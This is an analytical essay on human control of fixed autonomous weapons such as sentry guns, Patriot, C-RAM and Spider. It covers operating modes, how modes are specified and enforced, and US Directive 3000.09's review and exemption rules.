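# Human control, oversight and transparency of stationary autonomous weapons

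## What stationary autonomous weapons are and where humans control them

A stationary autonomous weapon is a gun, launcher or munition, fixed at one site, that can identify, select and engage targets on its own. Armed forces place such weapons along borders and around air bases and other sites they expect an enemy to attack. Some fire at people or vehicles, others at rockets, aircraft or drones. Human control ranges from a soldier approving every shot to a commander switching the weapon on and leaving it unsupervised for weeks.

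The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has switched it on, can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats this definition as the standard one. The definition depends on what the weapon does, so even a purely mechanical device can qualify. A weapon that a human supervises can also qualify, because the definition expressly includes systems that an operator can override. In 2026, the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss these weapons by consensus, settled on similar wording for lethal systems.

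Some definitions are narrower, which matters when judging a government's denial that it has autonomous weapons. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated in the same document that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Hardly any gun turret would count as autonomous under that definition, even if it fired at targets on its own. Lundgren and Wood suspect the wording had a political aim. The ministry has since softened it.

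### The main kinds

Remotely fired gun towers are a borderline case. They are not autonomous, because a soldier in a control room aims through cameras and fires. But the tower's sensors may find the targets, and the same motors could also work in an automatic mode.

A sentry gun is a fixed gun, aimed by sensors and motors, that guards a perimeter against people or vehicles. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found no other type of weapon with software that recognized people. The software relied mainly on heat and movement and could not distinguish soldiers from civilians.

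Land-based air defences are guns and missile launchers that shoot down rockets, shells, missiles and aircraft. A radar measures the target's position and speed, and a computer predicts its path. Engineers built the first automatic system during the Second World War, and the principle has changed little since. Counter-drone turrets are newer. They consist of a machine gun or cannon on a motorised mount, with cameras or radar and software that aims the gun at small drones.

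Mines are the oldest and simplest case. Lundgren and Wood count landmines as autonomous weapons under the US definition. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) reports that the CCW group largely leaves them out, partly because a separate protocol already governs them and partly because a mine reacts to whatever comes near and doesn't choose between targets. On either view, mines are a useful limiting case for human control, because a person decides where and when to lay a mine and no one makes any further decision until someone clears it.

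### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is one attack on one target, from detection to the end of firing. Dividing it into eight steps is enough to show where a human can act.

1. **Detect.** A radar, thermal camera or ground sensor registers something that stands out from the background. The human influence here comes earlier, from whoever set the sensitivity and masked off areas to ignore.
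2. **Track.** The computer joins successive detections into a path and keeps the weapon pointed along it. An operator, the person at the console, can follow the track or drop it.
3. **Identify.** Software compares the object with a stored description of a target. For Phalanx, a close-in gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980, the description is short: the object is approaching, its path will hit the defended point, and its speed lies between two limits. An operator with time to spare can check the camera picture or telephone a patrol.
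4. **Select.** Where there are several candidates, the computer ranks them, normally by how soon each will do harm. Israel's Iron Dome estimates where a rocket will land and may recommend saving the interceptor. The operator can change the order or rule a candidate out.
5. **Approve.** A candidate becomes something to shoot at. Depending on the operating mode (the setting that fixes which steps the machine may take alone), either the operator gives permission or the computer carries on without it.
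6. **Fire.** The operator can still cut a burst short. Some missiles accept an abort command in flight and some do not.
7. **Assess.** Sensors check the effect, and Phalanx does this too without operator input. Against people this step needs a human eye, since a wounded or surrendering person is no longer a lawful target. Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of one sentry gun, already retired, that could reportedly recognise raised hands.
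8. **Stop.** The weapon ceases fire and goes back to searching, unless a human changes its mode or makes it safe. If it goes back to searching, the next detection opens a new engagement.

Fire control takes three forms, depending on what happens at approval. Under human-approved fire ("human in the loop"), the weapon cannot fire until a human approves that engagement. Under human-supervised fire ("human on the loop"), the weapon fires by itself unless a human stops it in time. Under unsupervised fire ("human out of the loop"), the weapon fires by itself and nobody is in place to stop it. Boulanin and Verbruggen take the quoted terms from the campaign group Human Rights Watch. Supervised and unsupervised fire can run on identical software. They differ in whether a person is at a console with a working stop control and enough time to use it, which an inspector cannot establish by examining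 only the machine.

How much time is enough depends on the target. Rapier, a British air defence missile, takes six seconds from detection to launch, and an incoming missile flying at 250 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres in that time. Systems that protect tanks from incoming rounds can be far quicker. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite one that reacts in under a millisecond, which is too fast for the crew to supervise any single shot, though they can switch the system off.

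Speed is also the usual justification for letting a weapon fire automatically. According to the same survey, armed forces intend automatic fire for engagements too short for a human to respond. This argument is good for rockets but much weaker for people on foot. One South Korean sentry gun can supposedly lock on to a person 2.2 kilometres away at night. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second would take about 19 minutes to come within 500 metres of it, and someone running at 4 metres a second would take about seven. Terrain that hides people from the gun can shorten the warning to seconds. But on open ground, an army that wants automatic fire against people needs another reason, such as a shortage of soldiers.

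### Control before anyone reaches the console

Humans make many of the decisions long before the weapon first detects anything. Sari points out that in a typical autonomous weapon humans choose the category of target in advance and the machine finds members of it, so neither identification nor selection is ever wholly automatic. Britain argued similarly in 2018 that Phalanx does not select targets by its own reasoning, because it detects them using parameters its controller has set. The debate over what counts as selection could continue indefinitely, so anyone who has to set up or judge control does better to ask which human set each part of the decision, and how long before the weapon fired.

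Designers are the first people to control a stationary autonomous weapon. They decide what the sensors can detect, what the software treats as a target, which operating modes exist, and what the weapon does when its data link fails. In the systems that Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed, the weapons could fire only on types of target that humans had specified, and their recognition software could not learn new ones in the field. Design can also permanently limit the control that operators have. For example, if a camera's resolution is too low to distinguish a rifle from a rake, no staffing arrangement can compensate.

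Buyers can prompt changes to a weapon's design. One South Korean company first designed its sentry gun to run the whole sequence on its own, then added safeguards, including a mode that requires human approval, after prospective customers worried that the gun might make mistakes.

Then the commander sets the sector, the hours and the rules for firing, and decides when to switch the weapon on. For air defences, the commander also keeps the system supplied with the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, which it uses to work out zones where it is safe to shoot. Electronic "identification, friend or foe" can positively identify only friends, so an aircraft that sends no answer may be an enemy or an airliner.

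The operator can fire, approve, stop or switch modes, within limits that other people have set. An approve button shows that a human takes part, but how much the operator can find out before pressing it depends on the three people earlier in the process.

### What a fixed site changes

Kayser (2021) observes in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, a paper for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, that weapons that apply force in response to a sensor's signal have mostly been defensive, and often fixed in place with the operator close by. A fixed site makes control easier. Boulanin and Verbruggen list being able to map the surroundings in advance as one of the two conditions for autonomy to work at all, and the owner of a fixed gun can survey its whole field of fire. Engineers can measure ranges, block the gun from turning towards a village, and put up fences and warning signs.

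Stationary weapons can receive power and data through cables, which an enemy cannot jam by radio. This matters most where a human must approve or stop each engagement from a distance. Trophy, an Israeli system that protects vehicles, reportedly shuts down on an unmanned vehicle when it loses contact with its remote operator. A buried cable makes such a loss of contact less likely, but an attacker who knows where the gun stands can look for the cable.

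Long deployments make stationary weapons harder to control. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* page describes earlier autonomous weapons as limited in type, duration, area and environment. Fixing a weapon in place limits the area but not the duration. A sentry gun can stay live for months, through fog, snow and the growth of crops in front of it, and recognition software makes far more false detections in bad weather and against cluttered backgrounds. The ground survey also goes out of date, since a path that nobody used in January may be a route to school by September.

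Civilians may live, farm or graze animals inside the field of fire, and a gun that recognises only "human" cannot distinguish them from a raiding party. Some of the lawyers whom Boulanin and Verbruggen cite hold that even unsupervised fire could be lawful where one can reasonably assume that no civilians are present and the force is proportionate in the circumstances. Others answer that a weapon unable to tell civilians from soldiers can never lawfully fire on its own. Under the first view, somebody has to keep checking that the area is still free of civilians. Shooting at rockets over land can also endanger bystanders. At sea, Phalanx can engage fast boats as well as incoming projectiles, whereas the land-based Centurion can engage only incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute this difference to the greater danger of hitting the wrong target on land.

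### Capability, configuration and use

A hypothetical sentry gun at a fuel depot shows how a weapon's capability, configuration and use can differ. Its capability, what it could do, includes running a whole engagement alone in the automatic mode the maker sold it with. Its configuration, how this unit is set, is human-approved fire, and the army that bought it locked the automatic mode with a key kept at headquarters. Its use, what it did in actual engagements, is four firings in two years, each after an operator approved. A journalist with the sales brochure and an officer with the firing log could therefore both describe the gun truthfully and appear to contradict each other.

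The officer's evidence is also limited, because four approved engagements do not prove that the key stayed at headquarters for the whole two years, and a software update may unlock a mode that is locked today. Someone has to inspect the fielded unit to establish its configuration and reconstruct the engagement to establish how it was used. Even a weapon's capabilities can be hard to determine from a brochure. Kayser found that some companies advertise autonomy as a sign of innovation while others emphasize the human decision.

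Public counts of these weapons are mostly counts of capability, and the SIPRI survey, now a historical document, shows how little they settle. Boulanin and Verbruggen found automatic air defences, on land and at sea, in the arsenals of at least 89 countries. They found only three models of robotic sentry weapon, two South Korean and one Israeli. Across every kind of military system, mobile ones included, they identified 154 with some autonomous targeting:

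| What the targeting software could do | Systems |
|---|---|
| Engage without direct human involvement | 49 |
| Assist a human, who decides whether to engage | 50 |
| Assist a human; ability to engage alone unclear | 31 |
| Find targets for others, on surveillance systems (all but one known to be unarmed) | 24 |

For nearly one in four of the non-surveillance systems, two full-time researchers could not establish from public sources whether the weapon could fire on its own.

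The sentry guns show that what a weapon can do may differ from how it is set up. Boulanin and Verbruggen list all three models under "autonomous engagement" in an appendix, but they report in the text that two could only alert an operator, who then took control. They also report, citing the manufacturer, that every customer for the third had set it to fire only with human approval.

The survey also predates the counter-drone turrets now in service in Ukraine. Newer weapons are covered by a monitoring team that Stop Killer Robots set up in 2021. According to the group's *Research and monitoring* page, the team follows both existing systems and ones that makers have only announced. It picks systems for features that might inform the debate on autonomy, so its work is useful for looking up a particular turret but is a poor basis for updating the 2017 totals.

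## Writing the operating modes

Two armies may use a label such as "automatic" or "semi-automatic" for different arrangements, and a software update can change what the label covers, so the label alone does not establish how a weapon is set. A mode specification is a document that ties each label to behaviour that can be checked. An inspector who has the document, the weapon and its log should be able to catch a violation. An inspector could check a rule such as "The gun fires only if the operator pressed the approve button in the previous ten seconds". "The operator maintains appropriate oversight" is too vague to check, because no log entry could contradict it.

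For each mode, the specification has to fix:

- who or what acts at each step of an engagement, and what the operator must be able to see before acting
- the permitted target types, in terms the sensors can measure (size, speed, height), since no sensor measures hostility
- the sector and range, as bearings and distances from the mount, with any blocked arcs
- the hours, including when the authorisation lapses
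- the maximum number of engagements before the weapon must wait for a human
- who may change the mode, in each direction
- what the weapon does when its link, a sensor or the operator fails

The last item is easy to skip. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, summarises an expert meeting it held, where a participant asked what would happen if Trophy, the Israeli vehicle protection system, lost its link while on an unmanned vehicle. A speaker replied that nobody should use it with unreliable communications, and that an operator who let it run anyway would be accountable. That reply settles who is accountable, but an engineer still has to know whether the weapon keeps firing after it loses its link.

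### Patriot

Patriot is a US missile system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. It travels by truck and fires from a prepared site. The US Army's 1987 field manual *Operations and Training Patriot*, which the Army released to the public in 1994, describes the system's operating modes in the 1980s. Present settings may differ.

Two people at consoles in a shelter control up to eight launchers. One starts and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure the battery does not fire on friendly aircraft. In both engagement modes, the computer puts the most threatening targets in a queue. In semi-automatic mode, which is human-approved fire, the operator presses an engage button for each target, mostly in queue order. In automatic mode, which is human-supervised fire, the computer works through the queue and fires by itself. The operators mainly monitor, though they can still engage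 targets manually.

A separate setting governs identification. In automatic mode, the software adds up points for and against each aircraft and labels it, for example, as a friend, unknown or hostile. In manual mode, the operator assigns the labels. The manual recommends automatic identification as faster and more consistent. The two settings can be combined in four ways. In one of them, the crew presses the button for every missile, but the software alone determines which aircraft are hostile. An investigator who read "semi-automatic" in a log could therefore tell who fired, but not whether the operator or the software had identified the target.

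The battery's unit chooses the engagement mode under its standing procedures. Higher headquarters set further limits. The U.S. Army's 1997 manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* lists rules of engagement, airspace orders and weapon control status, a standing instruction on how sure a crew must be before it fires. A crew firing by hand can apply such rules directly. In automatic mode, the rules have an effect only if someone has turned them into settings or is ready to step in.

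The 1987 manual also shows how to check such settings. The battalion could retrieve each battery's stored data and compare it with what the battery should have been using. But when a battery reduced its search sector, the battalion received an alert while its map kept showing the old boundaries. An officer who missed the alert could believe that the battery was still searching the whole original sector. A specification should therefore also state where the current mode and limits are displayed, and to whom.

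In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) found that upgrades gradually turned Patriot crews from operators into supervisors. During design and testing, little explicit attention went to which tasks this left for the crew, or whether people could do them. After Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, recommended a move towards "man-in-the-loop" control. A specification that describes the operator's job in automatic mode only as "monitor" repeats the mistake of leaving the crew's tasks undefined. It needs to state which display the operator watches, which signs should prompt a stop, and how many seconds are available.

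### The land-based Phalanx

The land-based Phalanx, or Centurion, is the gun in the US Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar (C-RAM) system, which protects bases. According to a speaker at the ICRC meeting, the commander decides when to activate it, oversees it while it runs, and can deactivate it at any time. While active, the system detects, tracks, selects and attacks targets with some autonomy, but it fires only inside zones that its computer calculates from aircraft flight paths. The rounds self-destruct, so those that miss are less dangerous to people below.

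The main human decision is therefore to switch the gun on. A specification has to define activation as carefully as it would the use of the engage button in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, stating who may activate the gun, on what warning and for how long. Participants at the meeting asked whether the system's speed left a human enough time to intervene, and a speaker answered that C-RAM operates for limited times. Short activations reduce the chances for error, but they do not show that anyone could stop a particular burst. If nobody can, the accurate entry beside "approve" is "the commander, at activation", and safety depends mostly on the zones and the time limit.

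The speaker also reported no incidents of collateral damage in the previous 11 years. That is a good record, but it is poor evidence about guns that fire at people, because very few things other than weapons fly like a mortar bomb.

### Spider and its override

Spider is a US Army munition that soldiers lay on the ground instead of anti-personnel mines. An operator with a laptop controls a field of up to 63 units, each with six small grenade launchers. When someone touches a tripwire, the unit signals the operator, who decides whether to fire.

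The early Spider design could also fire without an operator's decision. In 2006 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, wrote in *Spider XM7 Network Command Munition* that the operator could direct the munitions "to act autonomously in response to intruders". Defense Industry Daily's *Along Came A Spider* describes this "battle override" as a mode that triggers the launchers automatically, and notes that it would create a problem under the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty, which the United States has not joined, bans mines that a person sets off by approaching or touching them. Spider was meant as an alternative to mines, but an operator could make it work like a minefield by turning on the override from a laptop, because the victim would then set off the weapon.

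The Army removed the override, and DOT&E stated in its 2009 report that "man-in-the-loop" control was now the only way for Spider to engage targets. The Army had begun a two-year programme in fiscal year 2008 to make up for the loss, which suggests that it had decided to remove the override by then. DOT&E judged that losing autonomous fire, together with the system's complexity, reduced a unit's ability to control and fight a munition field. DOT&E also reported that jamming had affected control of the field in an earlier test, and jamming matters more if every shot depends on the link.

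Spider was still useful under human control. After another test in May 2010, DOT&E assessed it as effective and lethal, provided that operators and observers communicated efficiently and had clear rules of engagement. It was still hard to sustain in the field. *US Army tests Spider 1A (video)* (Gourley, 2016) quoted an Army product manager who confirmed that a person must press the button.

DOT&E did not report how the Army removed the override. Engineers may have deleted the code or only disabled a menu option. The difference matters more now that US policy on mines has changed. In 2022 the Biden administration aligned US policy outside the Korean Peninsula with key provisions of the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024). President Trump has since rescinded that policy. In a memo of 2 December 2025, the Department of War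 (2025), formerly the Department of Defense, issued interim rules with no geographic limits. Combatant commanders, who head US forces in a region or function, may authorise mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. Every activated mine must destroy itself within 30 days of emplacement and have a back-up that deactivates it. The treaty still bans such mines, according to Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

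The interim rules would allow Spider's override but do not restore it. They limit how long a mine stays live but do not specify whether a soldier or the victim sets it off. They also allow the services to buy systems that troops activate remotely when a threat appears and deactivate when it subsides.

A review was to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days, and the interim rules stand until the secretary signs one. *Understanding Landmines*, a guide published by the Quaker lobby group FCNL in March 2026 or later, still treats the December memo as current and states that the United States has no ban on using anti-personnel mines. Anyone relying on the 30-day limit would need to check whether the secretary has signed a replacement.

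### A tower gun with four modes

Suppose the fuel depot from the earlier example now has a newer gun on a tower. The gun can fire at people, vehicles and small drones, and it has four modes: off, watch only, human-approved fire and human-supervised fire. The depot commander accepts supervised fire only against drones. A drone flying at 25 metres a second takes 24 seconds to get from 800 to 200 metres away, and several may come at once.

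| Step | Off | Watch only | Human-approved fire | Human-supervised fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | – | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Track | – | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Identify | – | Operator | Operator, from the camera picture | Computer, by size and speed; operator can reject |
| Select | – | – | Computer proposes one target | Computer; operator can reject |
| Approve | – | – | Operator, for one engagement | No one; computer waits five seconds for a veto |
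| Fire | Blocked | Blocked | One burst | One burst |
| Assess | – | – | Operator | Computer, by whether the track continues |
| Stop | – | – | Automatic after the burst; operator can cut it short | Same, and back to human-approved fire after three engagements |

The drone gets 125 metres closer during the five-second wait, which is acceptable for the depot. Supervised fire is also limited to a fixed sector, a range of 800 metres and two hours per authorisation.

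Each of the four modes can change to any of the other three, which gives 12 possible switches:

| From | To off | To watch only | To human-approved fire | To human-supervised fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | – | Allowed: shift leader | Barred | Barred |
| Watch only | Allowed: operator | – | Allowed: shift leader | Barred |
| Human-approved fire | Allowed: operator | Allowed: operator | – | Allowed: depot commander |
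| Human-supervised fire | Allowed: operator | Allowed: operator | Allowed: operator | – |

The operator can always reduce what the gun may do, immediately and without asking. Only someone more senior can increase it, one step at a time, so the camera and console must already be working before the gun can fire by itself. But this lets one tired or bribed operator disarm the depot. A commander worried about this could require a second person to approve "off" and still let the operator select "watch only" alone, since either setting stops the shooting.

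Suppose nobody specified what happens after a restart. At 22:00 the depot commander authorises supervised fire until midnight. The power fails at 23:50 and returns two minutes later. If the manufacturer programmed the gun to resume its last mode, it goes straight from off to supervised fire, a change that the table bars and nobody authorised. The two-hour clock may also restart, which would keep the gun live until 01:52, and the count of engagements may return to zero. The gun could then fire on the guards' own inspection drone, which they launch at 00:30 because they believe supervised fire ended at midnight.

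A restart could cause a worse failure even if all 12 entries in the table are correct. If the gun starts up before the operator's console, nobody can stop it until the console is running. During that time it is in unsupervised fire, which is not one of the depot's four modes. If the restart also reloads the manufacturer's target list, the gun may fire at people.

The remedy is to treat every such event as a change of mode and to name the new mode. The depot might choose "off" after a restart or a software update, and "watch only" after the link is lost, a camera fails or the operator does not answer a prompt. With these settings, an enemy who can cut the power can stop the gun from firing until the shift leader responds. The depot can accept that if it has armed guards.

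An air defence battery might not be able to stop fighting when it loses contact with its headquarters. Under the 1987 manual, Patriot batteries that lose contact with their battalion exchange target data directly and keep fighting. The U.S. Army refers crews to a separate technical manual for recovery after a program halt, so an inspector would need that document too.

### Means of enforcing a mode

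A specification describes how the gun should behave, and something has to hold the gun to it. At the ICRC meeting, a speaker distinguished limits in a machine's programming from physical limits in its hardware. Orders and passwords depend on people as well. The main options compare as follows:

| Means | How easily someone can change it | How visible the change is |
|---|---|---|
| Written order | At once, by anyone at the console who ignores it | Nothing shows on the gun; a log may record the switch |
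| Password | In seconds, by anyone who knows it | A log may record the login, but not who typed it |
| Software lock | Hard for the crew; easy for whoever writes the updates, on many guns at once | Invisible unless someone compares the installed software with the approved version |
| Physical key | In moments, by whoever holds the key or a copy | People nearby can see the switch; a register can show who took the key |
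| Break in the firing circuit | Only by someone at the gun with the missing part | Plain to see, especially with a numbered seal |

A password, such as the one on South Korea's Super aEgis II sentry gun, is better than an order alone, but soldiers share passwords, particularly on night shifts. A software lock is much harder for the crew to bypass, but it moves control to the manufacturer or a software office, which may be in another country and may not tell the site what an update changed.

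An inspector should ask exactly what a key locks. In the 1987 Patriot manual, each launcher has a key. Once the launcher crew has finished its work and the commander agrees, the crew turns the key to "remote" and has one minute to get at least 90 metres away. The control station gains control of the launcher only after that. The key gives the crew time to get clear, but it doesn't determine whether the battery fires automatically or semi-automatically. The control station's operators select that mode under written procedures.

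A break in the firing circuit is the strongest barrier because no software fault can fire a gun whose circuit is open. However, removing a plug blocks both approved and supervised fire, so it suits only the "watch only" mode. Running the circuit through the approve button is more useful, because the gun then physically cannot fire until someone presses the button. An operator might tape the button down, so the circuit should require a new press for every engagement, though even this proves only that somebody pressed the button.

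For the depot, I expect the best arrangement to combine a written order that sets the hours, a key held by the depot commander for supervised fire, and a wired approve button that only this key can bypass. A commander who might be an hour away when drones arrive will be tempted to leave the key in the switch, so the specification should name a deputy on site.

### One standard or several

The depot's rules allow the gun to fire by itself at drones but not at people. People disagree about whether international rules should also vary by target. A uniform standard, such as human approval of every attack, is simple to state and fairly easy to check, and no army can escape it by describing a site differently. But requiring human approval of every attack would prohibit supervised fire against mortar bombs, which arrive too fast for a careful decision about each one. A uniform standard loose enough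 to permit C-RAM could also permit a sentry gun that fires at people.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, argue for a variable standard of human control with five levels. At level 1, a human selects the target and starts the attack. At level 2, software suggests several targets and a human chooses among them. At level 3, software selects one target and a human must approve it. Level 4 is fire under human supervision, and level 5 is unsupervised fire.

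In this proposal, Levels 1 and 2 are the default and Level 5 is never acceptable. Levels 3 and 4, which give humans less control, need exceptions that states agree on internationally and write as "if-then" rules. The "if" part covers the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it behaves, and the "then" part sets the level. Level 3 may be enough against military targets that humans have already located, or where a human confirms that no civilians are present. Level 4 may be enough for systems that defend sites or vehicles with people in them, such as Phalanx, Iron Dome and the German MANTIS gun. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as learned decision-making, are a reason for more human control.

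Under this default, even the depot's human-approved mode would need an exception. It is only level 3, because the computer proposes one target and the operator approves or rejects it. Showing the operator every track and letting them pick would raise it to level 2 but would slow the response. Patriot's semi-automatic mode is between levels 2 and 3, since operators see the whole queue but mostly follow its order.

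A varying standard is a problem because somebody has to classify each site, and this will usually be the army that wants to fire. All three examples of the exception for defending occupied sites are air defences, but its wording limits only what the gun protects, not what it shoots at. A border post with soldiers inside is an occupied site, so a government could claim level 4 for a gun that fires at people. Similarly, the commander who would benefit from level 3 may be the one who confirms that no civilians are present.

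Amoroso and Tamburrini have a partial answer. States would negotiate the exceptions, so users could not invent them, and the treaty would include duties of transparency and verification. But negotiators can only settle the wording of a rule, not whether a particular valley is empty at a given hour, which often only the army on the spot will know.

I still think the varying standard is better, because mortar bombs and people on foot call for different rules. But its exceptions should depend on conditions an outsider can test, unlike "defensive use". For example, an inspector can check on a firing range whether a gun ignores everything slower than 100 metres a second, which would exclude every person on foot.

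## Approval and chain of command under national and international rules

The depot's mode specification states who may switch the gun from one mode to another, but not who let the army acquire a gun that can fire by itself, or who answers if it kills a shepherd. In the United States, both matters fall mainly under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ash Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the original in 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, describes the current version as the first major update.

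As the Harvard Human Rights Clinic pointed out in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, the directive binds only the Department of Defense. A civilian border agency could buy a sentry gun without following it. The directive also leaves out mines.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a human to approve each engagement. Because the rule covers commanders as well as operators, a commander may exercise this judgment when switching the weapon on, hours before it fires.

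The directive sets out how to get approval for weapons that fire without further operator input, but officials sometimes describe it as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official states that a human operator has always been "in the loop" under the directive.

Other clauses are easier to check. The weapon must complete engagements within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. The console must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs, show the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The depot gun that restarted in supervised fire after a power cut, with its two-hour clock reset, would fail the time requirement.

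The directive also uses the term "state transition matrix" for a record of how a system can move between operating states, similar to the depot's table of 12 switches. Changing the matrix, for example by adding a direct switch from "off" to supervised fire, may require the service to repeat operational testing of the whole weapon.

### The senior review

Most autonomous weapons need unanimous approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three both times. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

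Before development, they must check the design and the plans, verifying, for example, that the design allows for human judgment, that the way the weapon selects targets accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they need evidence that the service has demonstrated that the controls, training and procedures work, that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings and use. For a sentry gun, this monitoring should cover changes such as a nearby path becoming a route to school.

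Approval does not automatically carry over to later versions. The directive requires a new review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those covered by the earlier approval, but it does not specify how much difference is substantial.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause covers only the review, not the separate duties to test the weapon, train its operators and check its legality. A gun rushed to a base under a waiver should therefore still have test records and a legal review.

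### The exemption for static defence

Many fixed weapons never reach the three officials. The directive exempts autonomous weapons from the senior review if they meet all of these conditions:

- an operator supervises the weapon and can end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur"
- it selects and engages only materiel, meaning equipment and other objects
- it is there for local defence, to intercept attacks that leave little time or come in large numbers
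- the installation it defends has personnel in it, although the weapon may stand elsewhere and connect by network

In the 2012 version, since replaced, the Department of Defense excluded human targets more explicitly, allowing supervised weapons to defend manned installations "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The current version excludes them through the word "materiel". Both versions restrict the weapon's targets but not who may be killed when it attacks them. An aircraft is materiel even with a pilot inside, so the exemption can cover a missile battery that shoots down crewed aircraft. Patriot units destroyed friendly aircraft in 2003, which shows why the remaining checks on exempt weapons matter.

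An exempt weapon must still pass the checks that apply to every weapon, including testing, training, legal review and the rule on human judgment. The ordinary purchasing authorities decide on it instead of the three senior officials. Department guidance must also require these authorities to document why they consider the weapon exempt, both before development and again before fielding. An auditor with access should ask for that document first, because a weapon with neither an exemption record nor a senior approval has no visible basis for being in service.

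### One gun in three settings

Suppose a base has a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar bombs, and its commander considers using it in other ways.

| Setting | Senior review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fire at rockets | Not required | Meets every condition of the exemption |
| Supervised fire at people | Required, twice | People are not materiel |
| Unsupervised fire at rockets | Required, twice | No operator supervises it |

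Supervision is the weak point when the gun defends against rockets and mortars, because an incoming mortar bomb may leave the operator no time to stop the first burst. The definition concerns ending engagements before damage becomes unacceptable, so the army could argue that the gun meets it if the operator can stop it after one bad burst. The strength of that argument depends on what one burst can hit. If an airliner may be in the line of fire, stopping the gun after the first burst is too late, and the safe-firing zones have to prevent the damage that the exemption relies on the operator to prevent.

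The exemption does not cover using the same gun against people. The directive does not forbid this use, but the service would need the three officials' approval before developing the change and again before fielding it. A commander in the field cannot authorise the change alone. Under the directive, combatant commanders are responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon outside the exemption without specific approval.

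Human-approved fire at people is harder to classify. Guns that can only fire at targets an operator has selected are "semi-autonomous". They are exempt from senior review, whatever they shoot at, if they have no mode "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". The base gun has such a mode for rockets, and the depot's tower gun has one for drones but needs approval to fire at people. A service lawyer could argue that each mode fits one of the exemptions. On a stricter reading, the combination fits neither, and the whole gun needs a senior review. The stricter reading is safer because both modes use the same motors, sensors and software, and a fault could apply the drone rules to a person. A department working group can advise on such cases if a service requests it.

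The exemptions also use the word "intended", so they depend on how the military plans to use a weapon rather than on everything the weapon could do. A gun built with an automatic mode might count as semi-autonomous if the army has locked that mode and never intends to use it. In that case, unlocking it later would need approval, even though the hardware had not changed.

A gun operating with nobody at the console needs senior review even when it is used against rockets. The directive leaves a small gap because it defines an operator-supervised weapon as one "designed" to let operators intervene, and a gun still fits that definition when its operator is absent. But commanders must also use weapons consistently with their testing, training and approval, so a gun tested and approved with an operator watching is not approved for use without one. A revised directive could close the gap by requiring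 an operator to be on duty.

### The duty of legal review

In a legal review, a state checks whether international law allows a weapon's use before fielding it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. South Korea and Ukraine are members. The United States and Israel are not, although the US military reviews its weapons under its own rules.

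Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review before the purchase or modification of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, exempt or not. For the base gun, the lawyers would check whether it can distinguish incoming rounds from aircraft and where its own rounds fall. If the target is a person, they must also consider whether the gun can recognise a civilian, or a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. If it cannot, they can approve it only for places and procedures in which a person makes that distinction. The commander later has to apply those conditions, so an approval that omits them is of little use.

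A single legal review may not cover every mode of a weapon. If lawyers reviewed a sentry gun that fires only with human approval, and the supplier later enables automatic fire in an update, the update is a modification and needs its own review. If the automatic mode was there from the start but locked, the army might argue that the original review covered it. The review should therefore list the modes, target types and software version that the lawyers considered. Armed forces rarely publish completed reviews, so outsiders usually cannot check what they covered.

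### Who answers for an engagement

The directive divides responsibility along the chain of command. The military services are responsible for design, testing, legal review and certifying that operators are trained. The three senior officials are responsible for the weapons they approve, and combatant commanders must ensure the weapons are used only as approved. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must do so "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

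The official quoted by NOTUS placed responsibility for lawful use with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. That doesn't determine how to divide blame among the people. Suppose the gun, in supervised fire with a five-second veto, kills the shepherd because it classified a stick as a rifle. The operator had the last chance to stop it, but others had chosen the five-second limit, judged the camera good enough, and approved automatic fire at people in a valley where sheep were kept. If five seconds were too short to recognise a shepherd, those earlier decisions matter more than the operator's. An investigator can reach that conclusion only if each decision is recorded with a name and date. The directive contains no penalties of its own, and its review process has no role for outsiders. All members of the working group are federal employees or serving military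 personnel.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

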